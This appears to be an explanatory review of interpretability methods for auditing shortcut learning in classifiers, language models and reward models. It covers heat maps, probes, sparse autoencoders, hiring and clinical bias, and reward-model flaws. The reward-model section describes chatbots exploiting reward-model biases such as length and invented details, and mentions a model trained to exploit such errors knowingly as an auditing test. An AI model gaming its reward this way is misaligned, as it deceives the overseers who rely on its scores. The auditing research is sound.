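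The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, a weak similarity, so the maps of flawed and clean models differed on ordinary images. But two clean models from different training runs may also produce different maps, and an auditor usually has only one model.

When the researchers tested for each signal directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, its scores for flawed and clean models did not differ significantly.

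For all three signals, the training examples that influence functions ranked as most influential were more likely to contain the signal if the model was flawed, but only when the researchers started from an image that contained it. These examples also belonged to the correct class more often, which could make a flawed model look more trustworthy.

| Signal | Auditor tests for it | Auditor doesn't know about it |
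|---|---|---|
| Tag or stripes (visible) | All three approaches respond, but heat maps also raise false alarms | No clear warning |
| Blur (hard to see) | Only influence functions respond | No clear warning |

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen half of the participants about the possibility of spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

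| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, the explanations still lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and influence functions lowered the clean model's rating just as much. "Ineffective" is a slightly harsh summary of heat maps and TCAV here, but a one-point drop is too small to rely on when deciding whether to approve a medical device.

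### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information about unknown signals than this test suggested. They also criticised the similarity measures. In a simple example, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while perfect heat maps scored 1.

In their own test, they replaced the human auditor with a classifier. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean models to recognise computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a flawed or a clean model. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would give 50%.

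On one collection of shapes, the classifier identified flawed models from integrated-gradients heat maps with 99% to 100% accuracy. It did almost as well on images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the affected class, although a person would see nothing wrong with those maps. On the other collection, its accuracy was 72% to 83% with heat maps and 80% to 89% with a method that ranks training examples. Accuracy was usually lowest with a concept-based method, at 57% to 74% across both collections.

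Adebayo and colleagues tested whether an explanation would alert someone who did not know about the signal, whereas Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanation contains any trace of the signal that a classifier can learn to recognise from 140 labelled models. Building 70 models with the same flaw requires knowing what the flaw is, so the signal in Cardozo and colleagues' test is "unknown" only in a weak sense. Training the classifier on squares and stripes and then testing it on noise would have been closer to an auditor's problem. The near-perfect scores on unaffected images may also reflect some general difference between the two sets of models.

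Both results can therefore be right. Heat maps can carry traces of a shortcut that people don't notice, and the criticism of the similarity measures does not affect the study with 200 participants.

### Comparing a model with a detector for the suspected feature

Auditors can use information that people can't see by comparing heat maps statistically. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OSCAR. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model relies on a patient's sex to detect fluid around the lungs. The auditor trains two more models on data in which sex and fluid are unrelated, one to detect fluid and one to detect sex. OSCAR divides the heat maps of all three models into regions and ranks the regions by importance. It then calculates a partial correlation, which measures how closely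 the audited model's ranking matches the sex detector's after removing whatever the new fluid detector's ranking can explain. The correlation is high if the audited model and the sex detector rank regions similarly in ways that the new fluid detector doesn't share.

In the X-ray test, nearly all the training images with fluid came from women and nearly all those without it came from men. The partial correlation was 0.91 for one type of network and 0.79 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. By contrast, a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the first network's internal activity about equally well whether the training data were skewed (AUC 0.924) or balanced (0.909). Because both versions of the network contained information about sex, the classifier could not be used to tell which one relied on it.

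OSCAR does not require the auditor to know where the shortcut appears or be able to see it. Doctors generally can't tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but the method still gave a correlation of 0.89 for a model that detects Alzheimer's disease. However, the auditor must name the suspected attribute and have a record of it for every image. The method also misses any shortcut that the balanced model shares. For example, a hospital tag unrelated to sex would affect both fluid detectors and drop out of the comparison, as would a labeling error that affects men and women alike. A high correlation shows only that two models rely on the same regions, and they may use different features within them.

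A single ranking for a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that affect only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the three models image by image and groups the images with similar patterns. Of the ten most typical images in one group from a model that recognises blond hair, nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the model got nine wrong. The groups helped to locate errors, but covering the suspected regions did not always make accuracy more even. It narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups by 11.8 percentage points in one X-ray test and widened it by 9.7 points in a test on tumour slides.

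This method also requires a known attribute. The paper suggests that other tools could first propose candidates for an auditor to test one by one. That would bring back the problem of testing many candidates.

### Describing what the model heard

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require anyone to name a candidate proxy. A program silences or masks short stretches of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier's answer, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining sound in words. A language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and lists recurring concepts that set the class apart. A concept stays on the list if at least three of the audio-language models support it.

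They tested this on five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings of the target sound that always contained the second sound and another on recordings that never did. Four of the five classifiers trained with the second sound learned the shortcut. For example, the liquid classifier's score fell from 0.847 to 0.579 when the test recordings contained no female speech. The fifth, trained on dogs with ticking clocks, did equally well without the clocks.

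The program clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts, as "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". The fourth was wind in recordings of birds, which the program described only as "continuous sound". One of the six audio models had correctly identified the wind, but the rule requiring three to agree removed its answer. The rule guards against reports of sounds that aren't in the recordings, but it also discards correct answers that fewer than three models give.

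Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms among the six classifiers that had not learned a planted shortcut. With only six classifiers, a true false-alarm rate of almost 40% could still produce none. The count also covers only planted shortcuts, so it omits other listed concepts that an auditor would have had to investigate. For the clean applause classifier, these included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers traced "beep" to music that the program had cut short, "crowd noise" to real crowds in the recordings, and "explosion" to a misdescription of the applause itself.

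So the auditor did not have to know the shortcut in advance, but did have to recognise it on the list. Recognising it is easy when a program that should detect applause responds to laughter. The method also depends on the shortcut occupying its own stretch of the recording. Silencing short stretches would not isolate a hum from a particular microphone, because the hum would run through the whole recording, much as the blur covered the whole background of an image.

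### What dermatologists saw

Features that overlap or spread across an image are common in medicine. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) looks for such features in five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps that anyone could use.

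For each classifier, the team trained a generator to edit a photograph into one version that the classifier would label benign and another that it would label malignant, changing only what affected the classification. The researchers set the decision and checked which features changed, whereas in the previous section's counterfactual pairs an auditor chose a feature and observed the decision. Two dermatologists, who did not know which version was which, described the differences in their own words and together assessed thousands of images.

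All five classifiers used the darkness of the mark, as dermatologists do, and several used irregular patterns of pigment. But the dermatologists also noticed differences in the hair, texture and pinkness of the skin around the mark. The pinkness probably reflected lighting or camera settings. To check whether it affected the classifiers, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker moved one classifier's answers towards benign and those of one of the apps towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The researchers could not check most of the other features this way because no reliable tool could change them one at a time.

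The malignant versions also often had darker surrounding skin, especially for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The generator could not separate skin tone from lighting, so this does not prove that the classifier treated dark skin as a sign of cancer, but relying on lighting would also be concerning. A heat map would probably not have revealed this, since it could highlight the skin without showing that its colour mattered.

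Nobody had to suspect any of these features beforehand. The generator needed only the classifier's outputs, so errors in the recorded diagnoses could not distort its results. Deciding which features were legitimate still required medical knowledge. Hair, for instance, may indicate where on the body a mark is, and brown spots nearby may indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. The dermatologists were free to write down anything, but they could report only differences that they saw and could put into words.

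## Finding and editing concepts inside a model

The dermatologists compared images to work out what the classifiers used. Researchers can also look for a feature in a model's internal activity and change it there, which helps when nobody can edit the input cleanly.

### Encoding and use

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, *h*. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as a patient's race, from that list. The usual kind calculates

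*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* and *b* are learned and σ turns any number into a probability. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the layer encodes the property.

Finding a concept encoded in a model is weak evidence that the model relies on it. A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so its activity contains much information irrelevant to the question at hand. In the X-ray test of OSCAR, a probe could predict patients' sex about as well from a network trained on balanced data as from one that used sex as a shortcut.

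Researchers have to change the model's internal activity, *h*, to find out whether the output depends on the property. Let *u* be a direction of length 1, such as a concept vector from TCAV. Removing it gives *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*, and adding it gives *h* + α*u*, where α sets the strength. Researchers can also scale the component (*h* · *u*)*u* by a constant. If removing the direction changes the model's decisions, they probably depended on it. A change after adding the direction shows that the model can respond to it, but perhaps only at a strength that no real input produces.

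### How an intervention can mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing a direction can have the expected effect for the wrong reason, by activating a pathway that normally doesn't affect the output.

Suppose a hiring model's activity includes two numbers. The first is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is 0 for everyone. The model adds the second number to the applicant's score and doesn't use the first. A probe could read an applicant's sex perfectly from the first number, even though sex has no effect on the score.

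Suppose a researcher tests the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) by copying a woman's value along it into a man's application. The difference between the two applicants is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that to the man's numbers changes them from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and his score rises by 1. The researcher would conclude that the model favours women, but no real application produces a 1 as the second number.

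Copying both of the woman's numbers would have exposed the mistake, because doing so leaves the score unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend this kind of comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?* and prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Here the diagonal adds 1 and the remaining part, (1, −1), subtracts 1. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state without being a purer version of the concept.

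Such excesses are common when researchers train a direction to change the output as much as possible. In one test on film reviews, a trained direction moved a small language model's answer from "great" towards "terrible" three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

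In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried editing language models internally to correct a bias that instructions had failed to remove. They told the models not to discriminate and gave them real résumés with names that signalled race and gender. In a simple setting, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was under 2 percentage points for all four open models.

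Realistic details brought the bias back. Adding Meta's name, its location and a description of its culture to the prompt raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed these gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates restored them.

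The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over four wordings of the instruction not to discriminate, and it reached 15 with some individual wordings. The gaps always favoured Black and female applicants, the same direction Arcuschin and colleagues found. Meta's description mentions diversity, but deleting those passages made little difference. The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and never mentioned race or gender.

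To build the edit, Karvonen and Marks ran the open models on invented scenarios and averaged the activity for each group. The difference between the two averages, rescaled, gives a direction *u* at each layer. The edit replaces the activity *v* with

*v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*,

where *b* is halfway between the two groups' average positions along *u*. If the averages are 40 and 44, for example, the edit puts every applicant at 42. Plain removal would put them all at 0, far from anything the next layer normally receives. This may be why plain removal left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

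The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 in all of them. The cost to general ability, measured by a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, varied by model:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

MMLU does not test whether a model still judges résumés well. In settings without bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. This is reassuring, but the edited model could be accepting different people at nearly the same rate.

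When the only clue to race was a college, models favoured applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. The edit shrank this gap too, although the researchers had built the edit from other clues in a different dataset. This suggests the models were inferring race and not merely ranking colleges.

None of this required a record of job performance, but someone had to specify race and gender and supply examples of each group. The approach doesn't work for a feature that nobody suspects, because nobody has defined the groups to average.

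### Sparse autoencoders

Looking at the individual numbers in *h* doesn't help much, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites *h* as a few active parts out of many, in the hope that each part has one meaning. In the standard version,

*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) and *ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in *z* is the strength of one part, and the matching column of *W*₂ is that part's direction in the model's activity. Training minimises

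‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α × (sum of the numbers in *z*).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of *z* to zero. Other versions simply keep the largest few numbers.

The parts have no names at first. For each part, a program collects the texts that activate it most strongly, and a language model describes what those texts have in common. Researchers then check whether another model can use the description to predict where the part is active.

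The name given to a part of a model can depend heavily on the texts used to interpret it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a part of Gemma-2-2B that an online catalogue described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" but that responded to mentions of replacement heart valves in hospital notes.

To measure a part's effect on a decision, one sets it to zero and records how far the output moves, for instance the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Doing this separately for thousands of parts is slow, so researchers often estimate the change as

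−*z*ᵢ × ∂*m*/∂*z*ᵢ,

where *m* is the output. One backward pass through the network gives the estimate for every part. Like a gradient heat map, it can miss a part whose effect has levelled off, and averaging the gradient over several steps towards zero helps.

### Removing parts by hand

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested an early application, SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so no test on similar biographies could show whether the classifier had learned to detect profession or gender.

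SHIFT estimates each part's effect on the classifier. A person then checks what the influential parts respond to and removes those irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of such irrelevant parts. The classifier can then be retrained without those parts on the same biased data.

The table shows results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time.

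| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The classifier's training labels could not separate gender from profession. A person supplied the missing information, knowing that pronouns shouldn't decide whether someone is a nurse. That judgement is easy, but it would be much harder to decide whether a stroke model should rely on a part that responds to sinusitis.

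*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the person with an automatic ranking of how much each part contributed to predicting gender. But the ranking used balanced data, which SHIFT was designed to work without.

### A race feature in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace tried a similar approach on hospital notes, a harder case, using two Gemma-2 models. They looked for parts of each model that predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, but the best single part still predicted it with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It responded to "African American" and also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

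They then asked the models whether each patient was likely to become belligerent. Strengthening the part raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a part associated with white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. The models' explanations never mentioned race.

These figures probably exaggerate the part's role in ordinary use. The prompt told the model to write down the patient's race before answering. When the part was strengthened, the model usually wrote that the patient was Black, and those words could also have influenced its answer.

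Removal gave very different results in five tests on more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether a patient should get pain relief. Changing the stated race significantly changed the models' preference for "yes", so the models relied on race. Yet removing every part that the researchers had identified as racial left the gap between races unchanged in three tests and reduced it only slightly in the other two. In the test on uterine fibroids, the gap of 0.51 fell by 0.05. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

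An auditor who had only the removal results might have cleared these models. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is spread across the model's activity and mixed with medical concepts. Karvonen and Marks may have had more success because they edited a broad average direction at every layer, although their models and tasks also differed. But removing the racial parts from five layers at once didn't help Ahsan and Wallace.

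### Following the gradient from errors

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step method for finding suspicious concepts in an image classifier without retraining it or needing labels for the unwanted feature.

1. It cuts up the images that the classifier assigns to a class and records the activity for each patch. It then finds a small set of concept vectors that can be added together, never subtracted, to approximate that activity.
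2. For each misclassified image, it calculates how the loss changes with the activity *a* and takes one step towards the right answer: *a*′ = *a* − *d*∇*L*. The classifier itself stays the same.
3. It checks which concepts the step switches on or off.
4. It gives each concept the score ½(*E*₁ + *E*₂). *E*₁ is the share of missed members of the class in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches it off. *E*₂ is the reverse for images wrongly assigned to the class.

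A classifier might use water to recognise waterbirds. If it misses a waterbird photographed on land, the bird's features are already present, so the step adds water. If it mistakes a landbird over a lake for a waterbird, the step removes water. Water therefore gets a high score, and the method flags concepts that score above 0.55.

Vitry and colleagues tested this on birds, on celebrity portraits where blond hair correlated with being a woman, and on coloured digits. The unwanted feature matched the class in 95% of training images. They suppressed the flagged concepts and measured accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land. The ranges for digits cover three sets of images used to find the concepts.

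| Images | Original | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Portraits | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits | 31.2% | 15.0–30.4% | 4.6–19.1% |

The result is clearest for birds, where the flagged concepts were mostly vegetation and open water. But methods that use background labels and retrain the model have reached 87% to 93% on the same task with a larger network. In the portraits, the flagged concepts were features such as hair length and eye make-up, which only partly matched gender. For digits, suppressing the concepts made the results worse, perhaps because colour and shape were entangled.

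The method also raised false alarms in digit classifiers trained without any link between colour and class. It flagged one or two concepts per model on average, and suppressing them lowered accuracy. A threshold of 0.7 would have prevented this.

The method needs enough mistakes to study and correct class labels, so it fails when the labels are biased, as do other methods based on errors.

### How reliable the parts are

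In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. They expected the autoencoders to help most when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled. On average, adding the autoencoder probes to the available methods did not improve results in any of these conditions. In a direct comparison, the autoencoder probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

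A part's description can be misleading. A part described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Another part identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A part can also fail on text in the same language. For *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated a part, then checked whether the part responded. Of 1,347 parts with clear meanings, only 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, but the study had already excluded nearly four-fifths of the sampled parts, many because they were rarely active. Larger autoencoders, which researchers use to find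 more specific concepts, did worse on average.

Training a second autoencoder on the same model activity may produce different parts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activity from different random starting points. On average, a part reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most parts reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did.

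The unstable parts had little effect on how well GPT-2 predicted text, and together they covered much the same region of its activity in every run. They may still matter to someone looking for shortcuts. They tended to respond to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words, and a pattern that has little effect on predicting text in general may determine the model's output in a particular application.

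Autoencoders can also perform about equally well with different parts. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, one design reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its parts closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. In another design, the closest match to a part for medical topics such as cancer was a part for mathematical expressions and code.

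### Discovering concepts instead of acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the poor results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. A researcher can already detect mentions of dogs by training a probe on examples, or get a model to mention dogs by asking it to. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for listing concepts that nobody has thought of. In one study they cite, autoencoders produced more statistically significant hypotheses about what makes people click on headlines than prompting a language model did.

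They also point out that unreliable parts can still help researchers discover concepts. Once a part has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the part.

The evidence partly supports them. Ahsan and Wallace learned more from their race feature, which revealed associations with cocaine and incarceration, than they gained by removing it. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a punctuation feature could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's, which led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts in their dataset ended with a full stop more often. But they could have found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe on general text and seeing which words it responded to. SHIFT is the best example of discovery leading to a successful repair, though finding gender was not surprising.

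The argument about tolerance also applies only to false leads, which checking the suggested concepts can expose. Checking can't recover a concept that the autoencoder missed. Training several autoencoders and combining their lists would make such misses less likely but wouldn't rule them out.

An auditor can choose which parts to investigate by measuring how much each one affects the model's decisions, which doesn't require a record of the target. But a typical autoencoder has 16,384 parts, and if the auditor tested them all, each would need a p-value below about 0.000003 to pass a Bonferroni correction. It is more practical to shortlist parts using half of the data, turn each into a concept a person can recognise, and test those concepts with counterfactual pairs on the other half.

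## Reward models as proxies that train other models

A hiring model that relies on a bad proxy makes bad decisions about applicants. A reward model with the same flaw does further damage because developers use its scores to train another model, which learns to produce whatever scores well.

### From pairs of answers to a score

To build a reward model, developers show people a prompt *x* with two answers and ask which is better. They then take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), and minimise the Bradley–Terry loss

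−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)).

Here *y*⁺ is the answer the person preferred, *y*⁻ is the other one, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. A lead of 1 point means a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 points means 88%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can instead skip this training and use best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes N answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

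A reward model is a screening model for answers. It is meant to pick the better answer, but its training labels record which answer somebody chose, and a person in a hurry may choose the one that looks more thorough. For most requests, nobody can directly measure which answer is better, so accuracy on held-out pairs shows only how well the scores agree with other choices made the same way.

### What optimisation does to a small bonus

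Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one, and 0.05 points for each sentence. The chatbot's answers have between 4 and 24 sentences, with every length equally common. The longest answers get only 1 point more for length than the shortest, so the reward model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. It scores 100% on a test that pairs correct answers with wrong ones, and the test shows no harm from the length bonus.

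Now the chatbot writes 64 answers to one question, and 40 are correct. Those 40 tie on correctness, so the one with the largest bonus wins. The winner has 23 or 24 sentences about 98% of the time, although the average answer has 14. If developers train the chatbot to write more like the winners, its answers get longer, and the next round selects the longest of those. Eventually it may write answers longer than any in the test. Padding can then add more to the score than correctness does, because a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one if it has over 40 more sentences.

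Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving far from its starting point, which limits how much it exploits the reward model's errors but leaves the incentive in place. A model might also exploit these errors knowingly, and researchers have trained one to do so as a test for auditors.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a case in which a weak preference spread. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins, especially when users chose a "Nerdy" personality. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, OpenAI compared training outputs with and without these words and found that one reward signal scored the creature answers above otherwise similar ones. The habit had also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training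 before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, though it never had the Nerdy personality. Goblins are easy to notice, but a slight preference for confident answers could have spread in the same way without anyone looking for it.

### Finding what a reward model rewards

Counterfactual pairs show whether a feature raises the score, but not whether it should. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) therefore also used a judge, another language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5). For each feature, they measured the average change in score when an editor added it, and how often the judge preferred the version that had it. They counted the feature as a bias if it raised the score but the judge preferred that version less than half the time.

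The search starts with a language model that reads scored answers and proposes features. A program keeps the most promising ones, and a second language model suggests variations on them. The search was run on Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking of reward models at the time. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

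The oddest finding was that triple spaces between words could raise the score. The search reached this by accident, after a typing error in one sampled answer led to the candidate "spelling errors", then "repeated words", then "extra spacing". Typing errors and repeated words lowered the score. More worryingly, adding invented details to answers about events that never happened raised the score by 2.5 points on average. A lead of that size corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that people would prefer the answer with invented details, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time.

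This method depends on the judge having different faults from the reward model. If both favour a polished tone, the search will not find that bias.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's scores. Given two answers and which one scored higher, this explainer proposes behaviours that might account for the difference. An editor then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. *RewardExplainer* uses the passes and failures to train the explainer further.

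Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, which had no such training. A proposal passes if two edits each move the score in the right direction, however slightly. Edits that moved scores at random would pass a quarter of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence for a proposal.

Some individual effects are large, though. One prompt asked for the solution of 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0. One answer worked through several steps to reach 24, and another simply gave 4. Both are wrong, since the solution is −1, but the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. Removing the steps from the first answer lowered its score by 3.6 points.

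He and colleagues looked for biases in RM-Mistral-7B using 50 pairs of answers. They kept behaviours that passed both edits on pairs where the reward model's ranking differed from the human choice, and GPT-5.5 grouped these behaviours into six mechanisms. The table shows how each mechanism could change the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Mechanism | Change to the sentence |
|---|---|
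| Verbosity padding | Repeats the point in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and "around" with "approximately" |
| Contextual mirroring | Begins by restating details from the user's question |
| Scope broadening | Mentions other measures the user could consider |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can" with "should" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence of "roughly 80–90%" |

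Requiring a disagreement with the human choice helps to separate flaws from merits. But it also excludes any bias that the reward model learned faithfully from people, because the two agree on those pairs. The six mechanisms are therefore ways the reward model departs from the human labels, and they provide little information about how those labels depart from the target.

Researchers can also search the preference data before anyone trains a reward model on it. Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to RewardBench 2 without a reward model. Besides the length and refusal patterns already described, they found that a teacherly opening was associated with preferred answers to maths questions, and that headings were associated with the outcome on factual ones. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. That subset may have no surface patterns, or only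 ones that a line of code cannot express.

### Removing a bias from inside

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths questions with checkable answers. They paired a wrong answer first with a correct one of similar length, about 170 to 180 words, and then with a correct one padded to about 480 words. The oldest model, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded, which suggests that the model had learned to reward length rather than correctness.

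Several newer models had the opposite fault. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models were more likely to score the wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was padded.

To correct both faults, Fein and colleagues averaged the difference in last-layer activity between padded and short answers and removed that direction. In best-of-64 sampling on maths questions, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of correct answers among those selected rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the length bias had little effect on accuracy in this task. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

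Sparse autoencoders offer a more detailed view of the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's parts:

*r* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ.

An auditor can read each part's weight and change it without affecting answers in which that part is inactive. One part with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming. An answer deserves extra points for containing a calculation on some questions but not others, so the auditor can't tell from the weight alone whether this is a bias.

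An auditor may also miss parts that affect the score. In an earlier project, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, the researcher had not found all such parts and doubted that the method could find spurious features across a large dataset on its own. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a pattern of autoencoder activity that accompanies unstable preferences and can be used to detect them without retraining. However, such a detector could miss a preference for length if that preference is stable.

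In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with a specific bias, toward Markdown formatting. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one with formatting such as bold text and headings and one without. They then found the autoencoder parts that were consistently more active on the formatted version and set the top ten to zero. Most of the strongest candidates were in the network's first few layers.

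Six reward models were tested on RM-Bench, which has three levels of difficulty. On Easy pairs the correct answer has the better formatting, on Normal pairs both answers have the same formatting, and on Hard pairs the wrong answer has the better formatting.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six, before | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Average of six, after | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
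| Tulu, before | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Tulu, after removing its own ten parts | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Tulu, after removing ten parts chosen on Skywork | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |

A reward model that ignored formatting should do about equally well on Easy and Hard pairs. The edit narrowed the average gap only from 42 points to about 30. Some of the drop in accuracy on Easy pairs is desirable, because the reward models had been getting those pairs right partly by relying on formatting.

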